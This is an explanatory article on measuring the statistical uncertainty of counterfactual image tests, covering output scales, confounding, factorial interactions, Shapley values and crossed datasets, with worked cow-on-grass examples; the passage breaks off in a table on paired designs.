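# Statistical uncertainty in counterfactual image tests of feature importance

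## What a counterfactual image test measures

A counterfactual image test estimates how much one feature of an image matters to an image classifier, a program that assigns images to classes such as "cow" or "camel". The tester makes two versions of the same image, one with the feature and one without it, runs the classifier on both and subtracts one output from the other. The average difference over many images is the estimate of the feature's importance to the model. Testers use the method to find out, for instance, whether a face classifier relies on skin colour or an animal classifier relies on the background landscape. Some of the estimate's error comes from the particular images in the test and shrinks as the tester adds more of them. Adding images does not reduce the error that comes from the editing or from having only one trained model to examine.

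### The cow, the grass and the classifier's outputs

The usual example is a cow on grass. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) reported a commercial image tagger's labels for three photographs of cows. It labelled cows in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows by the sea, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but never "cow", though in one case they included "mammal". *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) gives the common explanation that a model can do well in training and still fail on a cow in the sand if every cow in the training images stands on grass and every camel on sand. Three photographs cannot establish this, because the cows by the sea may also have been smaller or in odder poses. A counterfactual test therefore keeps the cow the same and changes the ground.

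A classifier takes in the pixels and computes a raw score for each class, the logit, which can be any number. A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities between 0 and 1, and the class with the highest probability is the predicted label. For a classifier with only two answers, cow and not cow, a logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and the label changes there. The tester has to decide which of these outputs to subtract. Suppose that replacing grass with sand lowers the cow logit by 2 in each of two photographs:

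| Photograph | Logit, grass to sand | Probability, grass to sand | Label, grass to sand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close-up of a cow | 4 to 2 | 0.98 to 0.88 | cow to cow |
| Distant cow | 1 to −1 | 0.73 to 0.27 | cow to not cow |

Grass has the same effect on the logit in both photographs. Its effect on the probability is 0.10 in the close-up and 0.46 in the distant view, and its effect on the label is 0 and 1 respectively. Parafita and Vitrià (2019), in *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, say that the choice between class and logit depends on how the tester will use the result. That seems right, because someone concerned about wrong answers needs the label, while the logit also reflects changes too small to alter the answer. Probabilities are not always available. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, used the logits of SigLIP, a model that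 compares images with captions, and did not convert them to probabilities with the usual formula because SigLIP was not trained with it.

### The effect in one scene, and the average

The photograph from which the tester starts is the base scene. The property that the tester switches on or off, here the grass, is the factor, and the edit that switches it is a perturbation. If f stands for the classifier's output, the effect of the factor in one base scene is

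d = f(scene with the factor) − f(scene without it).

In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to distinguish women from men on pictures in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore eyeglasses. For one test picture, the classifier's probability of "woman" was 0.88. For a generated version without the eyeglasses it was 0.40, so the effect of the eyeglasses in that picture was 0.48. For another picture, with a classifier trained on a 60% to 40% split, the effect was 0.94 − 0.92 = 0.02.

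The average effect is the mean of d over a population of base scenes. *CEBaB* (2022), which concerns models of text, makes the same formal distinction between the effect in one fixed case and the effect in general. A factor can have an average effect near zero and still change the output for many individual images. Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, edited faces and counted how often a classifier's label changed between "attractive" and "not attractive". Brightening the picture changed the label in 19.2% of cases, but the changes were split almost equally between the two directions, so the average effect was −0.001. Giving the face black hair and pale skin changed the label in 18.0% of cases, nearly always to "attractive", so the average effect was 0.158. (They call this average the classifier's "bias", which differs from the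 statistical bias discussed below.)

One remedy is to report the two directions separately. *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* (Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues, 2022) defines two scores. The first is the probability that an image with both the attribute and the favourable label loses the label when the attribute is changed. The second is the probability that an image with neither gains the label when the attribute is added.

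The definition also doesn't specify what replaces a feature in the image "without" it. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, cut 100 horses out of photographs, pasted them onto various backgrounds and ran 20 classifiers on the results. Compared with flat grey, grass lowered the share of horses that the classifiers named correctly by 0.090, and a concrete wall lowered it by 0.145. The effect of grass is therefore −0.090 if grey replaces it and +0.055 if concrete does. Both figures are right, so "the effect of grass" is ambiguous unless the replacement is named. The effect may also change when there is no animal in the picture, because factors can interact.

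LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods for explaining a single prediction, belong to the same family. They divide an image into regions, run the classifier on many versions of the image with different regions switched off, and use the outputs to work out how much each region contributed. They usually test only a random sample of the possible versions, so their scores have their own sampling error.

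### Why edit at all?

It would be easier to collect photographs that happen to contain grass, collect others that happen not to, and compare the classifier's average output on the two piles. In the notation of causal inference, this comparison is

E[f | C = 1] − E[f | C = 0],

the average output where the factor C is present less the average where it is absent. The average effect of a counterfactual test is

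E[f | do(C = 1)] − E[f | do(C = 0)],

where "do" marks that somebody set the factor instead of finding it that way. The two agree when the factor turns up independently of everything else that affects the output. In ordinary photographs it seldom does.

Goyal and colleagues show that changing a feature can give a different result from comparing images that already differ in it. Their classifier sorted pictures of a single bar into horizontal and vertical. In the training data, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red, and the rest were green. Recolouring a bar changed the output by an average of 0.00, but comparing the red pictures with the green ones gave a difference of 0.21. With equal numbers of the two orientations, 60% of red bars and 40% of green bars are horizontal, so a classifier that uses only orientation will answer "horizontal" more often for red bars,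 by about 0.2. Orientation is a confound here, meaning that it varies together with colour and also affects the output. Similarly, if cows appear on grass more often than other animals do, comparing pictures with and without grass can make a cow classifier seem to depend on the grass even when it ignores it.

The plain comparison of unedited pictures can exaggerate a real effect. When 99% of horizontal bars and 1% of vertical bars were red, the classifier did use colour, with an average effect of 0.58, but the plain comparison gave 1.00. In one setting with photographs of bathrooms and showers, some with an object pasted in, the average effect was 0.13 and the plain comparison gave 0.23. These are constructed datasets, chosen because the true effect can be computed, so the size of the gap elsewhere is unknown.

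Wildlife photographs show how hard it is to remove confounds after the pictures are taken. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from fixed wildlife cameras. It misidentified 19.06% of animals at camera sites from the training data and 41.04% at new sites. The background is a likely cause, since each camera always points at the same patch of ground, but a new site also brings different light and sometimes a different type of camera. When they cropped every picture to a box around the animal, removing most of the scenery, the error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at new sites was still more than twice the rate at old ones. Neither the original nor the cropped results isolate the effect of the background.

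Unedited photographs do have one advantage. They contain no traces of editing.

### Why a fixed model still leaves uncertainty

A trained classifier is normally deterministic. The same pixels produce the same output every time, so each difference d is exact for the two image files that produced it.

The images are a sample. The tester has a few hundred photographs of cows on grass but wants to learn about cows on grass in general. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which is about testing language models, explicitly treats test questions as random draws from a larger population of unseen questions, and photographs can be treated the same way. Li's work assigned eight kinds of object to unfavourable backgrounds, such as trucks to the sea, and measured how far accuracy fell below the average over all the backgrounds. For twenty classifiers, the drop was 0.065 on one set of 1,600 photographs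 and 0.067 on a fresh set of the same size. The difference comes entirely from the change of photographs.

Editing adds another uncertainty, because the version "without grass" differs from the original in more than grass. Pasting leaves edges, and generated images also change details that were meant to stay the same. Li checked for this by pasting each object back onto its own surroundings, which should change nothing. On one set of 800 such pictures, 6 of 20 classifiers had a net gain or loss of more than 8 correct answers, and Li excluded those classifiers from the main analysis. Such checks are still needed with current editing software. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses recent text-guided editors and requires each edit to change enough inside the intended region and little outside it. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance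 Alignment*, erased objects from photographs and compared the results with placebo edits, which should not change the answer. On two models, the placebos moved the answers about a tenth as far as the real erasures did, which would be enough to obscure the effect of a weak factor.

The third source is training, which usually starts from random numbers and presents the images in random order. A second run on the same data therefore gives a somewhat different classifier, which relies on grass to a different degree. Comparing several published models does not measure this variation. Sahoo and colleagues point out that their three models are three training recipes, not three random seeds of one model. Li's 40 classifiers likewise come from 40 architecture families, so the spread among them mixes differences in design and training data with random variation between runs.

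### Three quantities under one name

"The effect of grass on the classifier" can therefore refer to at least three estimands. An estimand is the exact quantity a test is meant to estimate.

The effect in these images is the mean of d over the n base scenes in the test, for this one model. The tester computes this mean directly, so nothing has to be estimated except the quality of the edits. The effect in images like these is the mean of d over every base scene that the same selection rule could have supplied, still for this one model. The effect in models trained like this one is that second mean, averaged over all the classifiers that the same training procedure could produce.

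The results of a counterfactual image test generalise only to images that fit the rule used to select the test images. Li took objects from one public collection, scaled them to a fixed size and placed them in the centre of the frame. The results generalise to other pictures made that way, but not to a picture of a small horse at the edge of a cluttered scene.

An interval can belong to any of these estimands, and you can't tell which from its width alone. Li computed lower bounds of 0.042 and 0.045 for the two losses in accuracy above by resampling the source photographs 2,000 times while keeping the same classifiers, so the bounds apply to other photographs but only to those classifiers. Elsewhere Li resampled the classifiers instead, and that interval describes variation across models. Parafita and Vitrià started from a single synthetic image, drew 100 counterfactual versions for each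 value of a factor, and placed a confidence interval around the average output. That interval concerns only that one image, however many versions they add. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017), from econometrics, makes the general point using two standard errors computed from the same data, one much larger than the other. It finds both correct "but for different estimands", with the larger one assuming that the population contains groups beyond those in the sample.

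### Standard error, confidence interval and bias

A test might replace the grass with sand in 100 photographs of cows on grass. If the label changes from cow to not cow in 20 of them and never changes the other way, the average effect of grass on the label is 0.20 for these 100 photographs. That figure comes directly from counting the label changes.

The average effect in the sample is an estimate of the average effect across photographs like these. Its standard error is the typical distance between such an estimate and its long-run average that arises from which photographs happened to be sampled. It equals the standard deviation of the individual effects divided by the square root of their number. If the effect is 1 in a share p of the n photographs and 0 in the rest, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Here p = 0.2 and n = 100, so it is √(0.2 × 0.8/100) = 0.04. Another hundred photographs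 might well have given an average of 0.16 or 0.24.

A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) uses the common formula for a share of changed labels, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 0.12 to 0.28 for the cows. "95%" means that, if the procedure's assumptions hold, about 95 in every 100 such tests, each with new photographs, would produce a range that contains the estimand.

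One of those assumptions is that the estimates centre on the right value. Suppose instead that the cut-out edge around the cow changes the label in 5 of every 100 scenes where the loss of grass would not. The true effect of grass is then 0.15, while the estimates average 0.20. The gap of 0.05 is bias, the difference between an estimate's long-run average and the estimand. With 10,000 photographs and the same share of changed labels, the standard error falls to 0.004 and the interval narrows to between 0.192 and 0.208, which excludes the true value. The interval from 100 photographs contained 0.15 only because it was wide.

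Variation between training runs causes error that only testing more trained models can reduce, not adding photographs. Suppose that retraining the cow classifier many times would give grass effects with a standard deviation of 0.06. A test of one such classifier, even with flawless edits and unlimited photographs, would typically miss the average over training runs by about 0.06. This error is not bias, because the misses would cancel over repeated training.

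## Testing with neither factor, one factor and both

Replacing the grass behind a cow measures the effect of grass in pictures that contain a cow. The effect may be different in an empty field. To check, the tester also has to vary whether the cow is present, which gives four versions of each base scene: neither cow nor grass, the cow only, the grass only, and both. Each combination is called a cell. In the examples below, sand replaces the grass and nothing replaces the cow, so the "neither" cell shows an empty stretch of sand.

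### Simple effects, main effects and interaction

Write f(1, 0) for the classifier's output when the cow is present and the grass is absent, and likewise for the other cells. The cow then has two simple effects, one for each kind of ground:

on sand: f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)

on grass: f(1, 1) − f(0, 1).

The main effect of the cow is the average of its two simple effects:

½ {[f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)] + [f(1, 1) − f(0, 1)]}.

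The interaction is the difference between them:

[f(1, 1) − f(0, 1)] − [f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)] = f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0).

The interaction formula is symmetric in cow and grass, so grass changes the effect of the cow by the same amount as the cow changes the effect of grass. If the interaction is zero, each factor adds the same amount whether or not the other is present.

Suppose that a classifier gives these average probabilities of "cow" over a set of base scenes:

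| | On sand | On grass | Effect of grass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cow | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Cow | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Effect of cow | 0.40 | 0.70 | |

The main effect of the cow is (0.40 + 0.70)/2 = 0.55, and the main effect of the grass is (0.20 + 0.50)/2 = 0.35. The interaction is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30, which also equals 0.50 − 0.20.

These definitions come from the statistics of factorial experiments, which vary several factors at once. *Causal inference from treatment-control studies having an additional factor* (2022) gives every unit four potential outcomes, one for each combination of the two factors, and averages two "conditional effects" (called simple effects here) into a main effect. In an experiment on people, researchers see only one of a person's four outcomes, because the same person can't both take a drug and not take it. But someone testing a classifier can run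 it on all four versions of a scene and calculate the interaction for that scene alone.

Published figures need some care because papers use the same words for different quantities. *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (2021) defines the interaction as the difference between two conditional effects, as above. *Causal inference from 2^k factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* (2012) defines every factorial effect as the average of one half of the outcomes minus the average of the other half. This leaves main effects unchanged but halves the interaction between two factors, so the interaction between the cow and the grass would be 0.15. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), a paper on language models, first describes a main effect as a factor's average influence, but its formula uses effects "measured in isolation", which would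 make the "main effects" here 0.40 and 0.20.

### Why removal, insertion and averaging disagree

Even a tester who isn't interested in interactions has to choose which cells to compare, and the choice affects the result. One common test starts with the image containing both factors and removes one. Another starts with the image containing neither and adds one.

| | Cow | Grass | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
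| Removal from "both" | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| Insertion into "neither" | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Main effect | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.90 |

The output rises by 0.90, from 0.05 with neither factor to 0.95 with both. The removal effects add up to 0.30 more than this because removing either factor also removes the interaction, the 0.30 that appears only when both are present, so it is counted twice. The insertion effects add up to 0.30 less because each factor is inserted without the other, which leaves the interaction out. Each main effect includes half of the interaction, so the main effects add up to exactly 0.90.

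Each row is the right measure for some question. A farmer whose classifier was trained only on images of cows in meadows, and who plans to use it on a beach, needs to know how much is lost without the grass. This is the removal effect, 0.50. Someone worried about false alarms in empty meadows needs the effect of grass when there is no cow, which is 0.20. Alipour and colleagues call their two scores "necessity" and "sufficiency". These correspond only roughly to removal and insertion, because the images used for the sufficiency score may well contain other factors that push towards the favourable label.

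The main effect suits someone who wants a single figure per factor, but it weights scenes with and without grass equally. If nine in ten of the pictures the classifier will be used on have grass, the weighted average of the cow's simple effects is 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.67, compared with a main effect of 0.55. *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* allows for such weighting by defining general effects as weighted averages of conditional effects.

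With two factors, the main effect is also the Shapley value, the quantity that SHAP estimates for the regions of an image. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among the players who earned it together. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, give the general formula for a player i in a game with M players:

φᵢ = (1/M) Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)] / C(M − 1, |S|).

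The sum runs over every group S of the other players, v is the payoff to a group, and C(M − 1, |S|) is the number of groups of that size. For images, the players are the factors and the payoff is the output less the output with neither factor. With M = 2 there are only two groups that the cow can join, the empty one and the one that consists of the grass. Both have a C of 1, so

φ(cow) = ½ {[f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)] + [f(1, 1) − f(0, 1)]},

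which is the main effect. The same result follows from adding the factors in a random order and recording what each one contributes when it arrives. If the cow comes first it contributes 0.40 and the grass then contributes 0.50. If the grass comes first it contributes 0.20 and the cow 0.70. The averages over the two orders are 0.55 and 0.35. (With three or more factors the Shapley value and the main effect weight the simple effects differently and need not agree.)

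*Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) lists three alternative ways to summarise a feature's influence: removing it individually, including it individually and taking its Shapley value. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a longer paper on the same framework, covers 26 explanation methods and calls the Shapley value the most complete summary of how a model works, but notes that it is slow to calculate and can be hard for users to interpret. With two factors it is quick to calculate, since four runs of the classifier per scene are enough. "Most complete" seems too generous, though, because a Shapley value gives only one number per factor, which cannot show whether the factors work together or substitute for each other.

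The choice of replacement also affects every row of the table. Merrick and Taly illustrate this with a toy model that recommends a job applicant only if the applicant is male and a good lifter. The two features have identical roles in the model. For an applicant with both, choosing replacement values uniformly gives each feature an attribution of 0.375. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that draws replacement values from the other applicants, gives 0.05 to being male and 0.45 to lifting. Being male gets less because 90% of the applicants are male, so the replacement value is usually also "male". Similarly, replacing the grass in an image with the ground from a random cow photograph would understate the effect of grass, because most of the replacements would also be grass.

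### When either factor is enough, and when both are needed

The disagreement is largest with two simple kinds of classifier. Suppose each classifier outputs a label, 1 for "cow" and 0 for anything else. One outputs 1 if it detects the animal, the grass or both, and the other outputs 1 only if it detects both. The table adds a classifier whose output rises by 0.5 for each factor present, and one that outputs 1 when exactly one factor is present. The two factors have equal effects in all four cases, so each figure in the table applies to both.

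| Rule | Neither | One | Both | Removal | Insertion | Main effect | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Each adds half | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Exactly one | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

If either factor is enough, removing only the cow or only the grass changes nothing, so a tester who relied on removal would conclude that the classifier uses neither. If both are needed, inserting only one changes nothing, so a tester who relied on insertion would make the same mistake. Calculating the main effects avoids both mistakes, but they are 0.5 for three quite different classifiers, and only the interaction distinguishes these. For a classifier that gives the label only when exactly one factor is present, the main effects are zero even though the label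 depends entirely on the two factors.

The same problem arises in activation patching, where a researcher replaces the activity of one component of a language model with its activity from a different input and watches the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) compares "noising", which spoils one component in a run that otherwise works, with "denoising", which repairs one component in a spoiled run. When the output needs two components together, noising finds both and denoising finds neither. When either component is enough, the results are reversed. Noising corresponds to removal and denoising to insertion, though the paper's comparison concerns hypothetical circuits, not measured ones.

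Inserting factors one after another does not solve the problem. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes a search that repairs one component, finds no change in the output, and treats that component as irrelevant but leaves it repaired. When the search then repairs a second component, the output changes, and the second component gets all the credit. Similarly, a tester might add a cow to an empty beach and see no effect, then add grass and see the label change to "cow". The tester would conclude that the classifier uses only grass, but would have concluded that it uses only cows if they had added the grass first.

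An average interaction of zero can also mislead. If either factor is enough in half the base scenes, perhaps because the cow is large and the grass bright, and both are necessary in the other half, the average outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, the same as in the "each adds half" row. But the interaction is −1 in the first half of the scenes and +1 in the second, so the factors don't simply add in any scene. *Causal inference from 2^k factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* points out that the estimand need not be a mean, and that the median or other quantiles of the effects in individual units may be more meaningful. These are easy to report in an image test because the tester has all four outputs for every scene.

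### What the tester cannot learn without a cell

Both main effects and the interaction use all four outputs, so leaving out any one cell makes all three impossible to calculate. Two simple effects always survive. In the cow example, the fact that a probability lies between 0 and 1 still puts limits on the interaction:

| Missing cell | Simple effects that remain | What the tester cannot learn | Possible interaction |
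| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | Removing the cow or the grass from "both" | How high the output is with no factor at all | 0.25 to 1.25 |
| Cow only | Adding grass to bare sand; adding a cow to grass | Whether the classifier recognises a cow off grass | −0.25 to 0.75 |
| Grass only | Adding a cow to bare sand; adding grass under a cow | Whether grass alone raises a false alarm | −0.45 to 0.55 |
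| Both | Inserting the cow or the grass into "neither" | Whether the factors strengthen or replace each other | −0.65 to 0.35 |

Without the "neither" cell, the tester in this example would still know that the interaction is positive, but with other outputs the sign could be unknown there too. In the other three rows the sign is unknown, and collecting more photographs for the remaining cells would not determine it.

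The "neither" cell provides the baseline for measuring the effect of one factor alone, but testers skip it most readily because a picture with neither factor seems uninformative. Without that baseline, a "cow" probability of 0.25 for an empty meadow is hard to interpret. If bare sand gets 0.05, grass has raised the probability by 0.20. If bare sand also gets 0.25, grass has had no effect, and the classifier gives "cow" a high probability even when both factors are absent.

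A study that fills all four cells is Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, who tested multimodal language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text. They divided photographs by whether they contained a target object, such as a fire hydrant, and a cue that often accompanies it, such as a road, and asked the model whether it saw the object. For GPT-4o-mini on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, these are the shares of "yes" answers, averaged over kinds of object:

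| | Without the cue | With the cue | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the object | 1.4% | 11.2% | 9.8 points |
| With the object | 67.6% | 88.0% | 20.4 points |

The 10.6-point difference between the gaps in the two rows doesn't support a claim of interaction. The photographs are unedited, so those with a road differ from those without one in many other ways. Hosseini and colleagues also picked the cue with the largest gap for each kind of object, and did so separately for pictures with and without the object. The two rows may therefore concern different cues, and picking the largest of many gaps tends to exaggerate both gaps. The table does show that both missed objects and false alarms occur. A test confined to pictures with the object would have found only the missed objects.

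The same work shows that the output for "neither" depends on the image used to represent it. Qwen2-VL answered "yes" to questions about COCO objects 5.5% of the time when shown completely black images, and 1.8% of the time when shown ordinary photographs with neither the object nor the cue. For LLaVA-v1.6, the rates were 0% and 2.7%. A black image can therefore set the baseline too high for one model and too low for another. An empty version of the actual scene is safer, if the tester can make one.

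### Interaction depends on the output scale

The earlier example of the close-up and the distant cow showed that one change in the logit can produce different changes in probability. Interactions inherit this problem. Take two factors that each add 3 to the logit whatever else is in the picture, so that on the logit scale there is no interaction. What happens to the probability depends on where the logit starts:

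| Logit: neither, one, both | Probability: neither, one, both | Interaction in probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −6, −3, 0 | 0.002, 0.047, 0.500 | 0.41 |
| −3, 0, 3 | 0.047, 0.500, 0.953 | 0 |
| 0, 3, 6 | 0.500, 0.953, 0.998 | −0.41 |

With logits of 0, 3, 3 and 6, the interaction in probability is 0.998 − 0.953 − 0.953 + 0.500, or about −0.41. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the second factor can barely raise an output that is already 0.953. Inserting one factor when neither is present adds 0.45, while removing one when both are present subtracts less than 0.05. These results look much like those of the classifier for which either factor is enough. If the logits start from −6 instead of 0, the same insertion and removal give results more like those of the classifier that needs both.

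The interaction in the worked example is 0.30 in probability and about 1.30 in logits, but about −0.86 in log probability. On sand, the cow raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.45, a factor of 9. On grass, it raises the probability from 0.25 to 0.95, a factor of only 3.8. Grass therefore makes the cow's effect larger in percentage points but smaller as a ratio, and the interaction in log probability is negative because a logarithm turns ratios into differences. If the four probabilities came from a single scene and the label changed at 0.5, only the version with both factors would be labeled "cow", and the interaction in labels would be 1.

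The result for GPT-4o-mini also reverses when the scale changes. In percentage points, the cue has twice as large an effect when the object is present as when it is absent. In log-odds, the scale that logits use, the cue's effect is about 1.3 with the object and 2.2 without it.

The statement "the two factors interact" is therefore incomplete unless it names an output. Some interactions remain under any rescaling that keeps the outputs in the same order. If grass has exactly no effect without a cow and some effect with one, no such rescaling can make the two effects equal. The same is true when adding the second factor reverses the direction of the first factor's effect. When the first factor's effect changes only in size, as in the worked example, rescaling can remove the interaction or change its sign.

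As with a single effect, the right scale depends on how the tester will use the result. The logit scale suits testing whether the network combines two cues by adding them, because a ceiling on the probability cannot by itself produce an interaction on that scale. Readers can try other scales if the tester publishes the four outputs for each scene. The four average probabilities are not enough, because readers cannot calculate the average logit from them.

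### BAM and later crossed datasets

In *BIM*, Yang and Kim (2019) built an early image collection that systematically crossed two factors, object and scene. A later version of the paper renames the dataset BAM. To check explanation methods, the programs that highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier, they needed classifiers for which they already knew what mattered. They cut 10 kinds of object out of photographs and pasted them into 10 kinds of scene, each at a random position and at between a third and a half of the scene's size. The collection has 100,000 images, and each kind of object appears equally often in each kind of scene.

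Yang and Kim trained one classifier to name the object and another to name the scene. Because the two are unrelated in the training images, the object offers no clue to the scene and the scene none to the object. To check that each classifier had learned to ignore the irrelevant factor, they removed the factors one at a time, putting flat grey in place of a scene and leaving the original scene in place of an object. The *BIM* version of the paper reports these accuracies:

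| Test images | Object classifier | Scene classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object in scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 93.6% |

Removing the irrelevant factor changed accuracy by 2.0 points for one classifier and 0.4 for the other. Removing the relevant factor left both at about 10%, the accuracy expected from guessing among ten classes. Without the scene, the object classifier got 1.6% of its previously correct images wrong, but it corrected enough earlier errors to raise its overall accuracy. Removing a pasted object also removes the traces of pasting, which may account for some of these changes.

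The reported tests have no "neither" cell, which here would be a plain grey image. Its accuracy can be calculated without running the test. Every such image is identical, so the classifier gives them all the same label, and with ten equally common classes that label is right for 10% of them. Using that figure gives interactions of about −2 points for the object classifier and +1 for the scene classifier, both close to zero. Logits and the probability of a particular class can't be calculated this way. A scene classifier might well favour one class when given a blank image, and only running it would show which.

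Yang and Kim also varied how much one object revealed about the scene. They made ten training sets in which dogs appeared in 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the scene classes, always including bamboo forest, and trained one classifier on each. When bamboo forest was the only scene with dogs, removing the dog at test time cut accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. With dogs in two of the ten classes, accuracy fell from 98% to 77%, and with dogs in all ten, from 95% to 93%. So the classifier relied very little on the dog when dogs appeared in every class and didn't help identify the scene. The difference between the 19-point and 21-point drops is too small to interpret with a single training run per set.

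In the four-cell comparison, these figures measure the effect of the dog when the forest is present. They do not include how often the classifier answers "bamboo forest" for a dog on grey or in a kitchen. The fall from 97% to 78% could have come from a classifier that needed both the dog and the bamboo in difficult pictures, or from one that answered "bamboo forest" to any dog. The later version of the paper recognises a related problem. It argues that tests that remove highlighted features and look for a drop in accuracy rely on there being a unique set of important features, which may not exist. For example, there is no unique set if either factor is enough for the classifier.

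*XAI-Units* (2025), a later toolkit for checking explanation methods, lists BAM as having no ground truth available, although Yang and Kim promoted its ground truth in their title. The disagreement is probably about how strictly to define the term. Crossing the factors in training gives a network no reason to use the irrelevant one but does not prevent the network from using it, so Yang and Kim had to verify the result. They can then claim that a dog matters more to one classifier than to another, but they do not have an exact value for how much it matters to either.

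Crossing the two factors in the training images affects what a classifier learns, while crossing them in the test images determines what a tester can find out about it. Several newer datasets allow crossing in the test images, but they do not always provide all four cells. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes UrbanCars as a set of pictures of urban and country cars, with 1,000 images for testing, in which the makers control the background and an accompanying object independently. *Inference Dynamics* pairs each picture with one version that lacks the background cue and another that lacks the object cue, which gives two removal effects. Measuring the interaction would also require a version with both cues removed.

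Other collections vary factors that are always present. *Seeing Is Not Addressing* (2026) introduces FactorAtlas, a set of 23,040 computer-rendered images that combine 8 shapes, 12 hues and 10 surface patterns, each in 24 settings that vary the pose, light and background. Each value of one factor appears equally often with every combination of the others. The set is good for measuring the effect of changing red to blue and whether that effect depends on shape. It has no "neither" cell, because every object has some hue and some shape, so it leaves the importance of hue in general undefined.

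Image generators do not always produce the requested combination of factors. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) used an image generator to make 64 pictures of animals and then replace the animals' body surfaces to cover every combination of texture and pattern, which gave 1,600 images. Four people checked each image, and after some regeneration all four approved 1,103, leaving almost a third of the planned grid missing. If some combinations fail more often than others, a plain average over the remaining images no longer weights the factors equally, and the estimate of one factor's main effect includes part of another's. Keeping only the base scenes for which every needed version passed would restore the balance, but would leave fewer scenes and perhaps easier ones.

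Even a complete grid helps only if the analysis includes the interactions. In *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, Sarkar (2026) trained a classifier to name simple shapes in images where each shape's horizontal position identified it, then tested it on images balanced across positions. For each factor, he calculated an F statistic, the variation in the classifier's error between the factor's levels divided by the variation within them. It was 45.9 for orientation, another fault he had deliberately introduced, and only 2.1 for position, although the position result was still statistically significant.

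The four-cell reasoning would predict a low figure for position. A classifier that infers shape from position does well when the two agree as they did in training and badly when they do not. Averaged over all the shapes, it does about equally well at every position, so position has almost no main effect and its influence is in the interaction with shape. Sarkar acknowledges that the analysis covers only main effects and that settings with strong interactions may need larger designs. After further training, the figure for position fell from 2.1 to 1.0, which Sarkar interprets as the removal of the shortcut. The drop is weak evidence for that, because the test was already insensitive to the shortcut.

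## How many images are needed

The number of images a test needs depends mostly on how much the factor's effect varies from scene to scene. If replacing grass with sand lowers the probability of "cow" by almost exactly 0.10 in every photograph, a few photographs are enough. If it lowers the probability by 0.60 in some and raises it by 0.20 in others, the average over a few photographs could be far from the average over all scenes.

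### The standard error of an average effect

Let d₁, d₂, …, dₙ be the effects in n base scenes and d̄ their average. Their standard deviation is

s = √[Σ(dᵢ − d̄)²/(n − 1)].

If the scenes are independent draws, their variances add, so the sum of n effects has a variance of ns². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves s²/n. The standard error is the square root of that:

SE = s/√n.

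With s = 0.3, a test of 100 scenes has a standard error of 0.03, and a test of 400 scenes has a standard error of 0.015. Halving the error takes four times as many scenes. The formula fails if the scenes are not independent, such as when many photographs come from one source. The number of sources then matters too. The title of *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) makes the same point about tests of language models.

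Running an ordinary, deterministic classifier twice on the same picture gives no new information. Multimodal language models usually choose their words partly at random, so some of the variation in d comes from the replies. Asking each question K times and averaging divides that part of the variance by K but doesn't change the variation between scenes. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives an example in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. If the model's probability for each possible answer is available, the tester can use that instead and eliminate the variance from random replies.

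SHAP scores are averages too. Merrick and Taly point out that the usual methods average over small samples of replacement values without quantifying the uncertainty this causes. They propose scoring the input against one reference input at a time and averaging the results, so that the tester can put a confidence interval around the final score.

### What pairing gains

Suppose that the output has the same standard deviation σ across scenes whether the ground is grass or sand, and that ρ is the correlation between the two versions of a scene. The variance of their difference is

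s² = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

If the tester instead photographed n cows on grass and n different cows on sand, the two averages would be independent and the variance of their difference would be 2σ²/n. A paired design therefore multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ. With σ = 0.3 and 100 scenes:

| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the effect, s | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 0.52 | 0.052 |
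| 0 (same as unpaired) | 0.42 | 0.042 |
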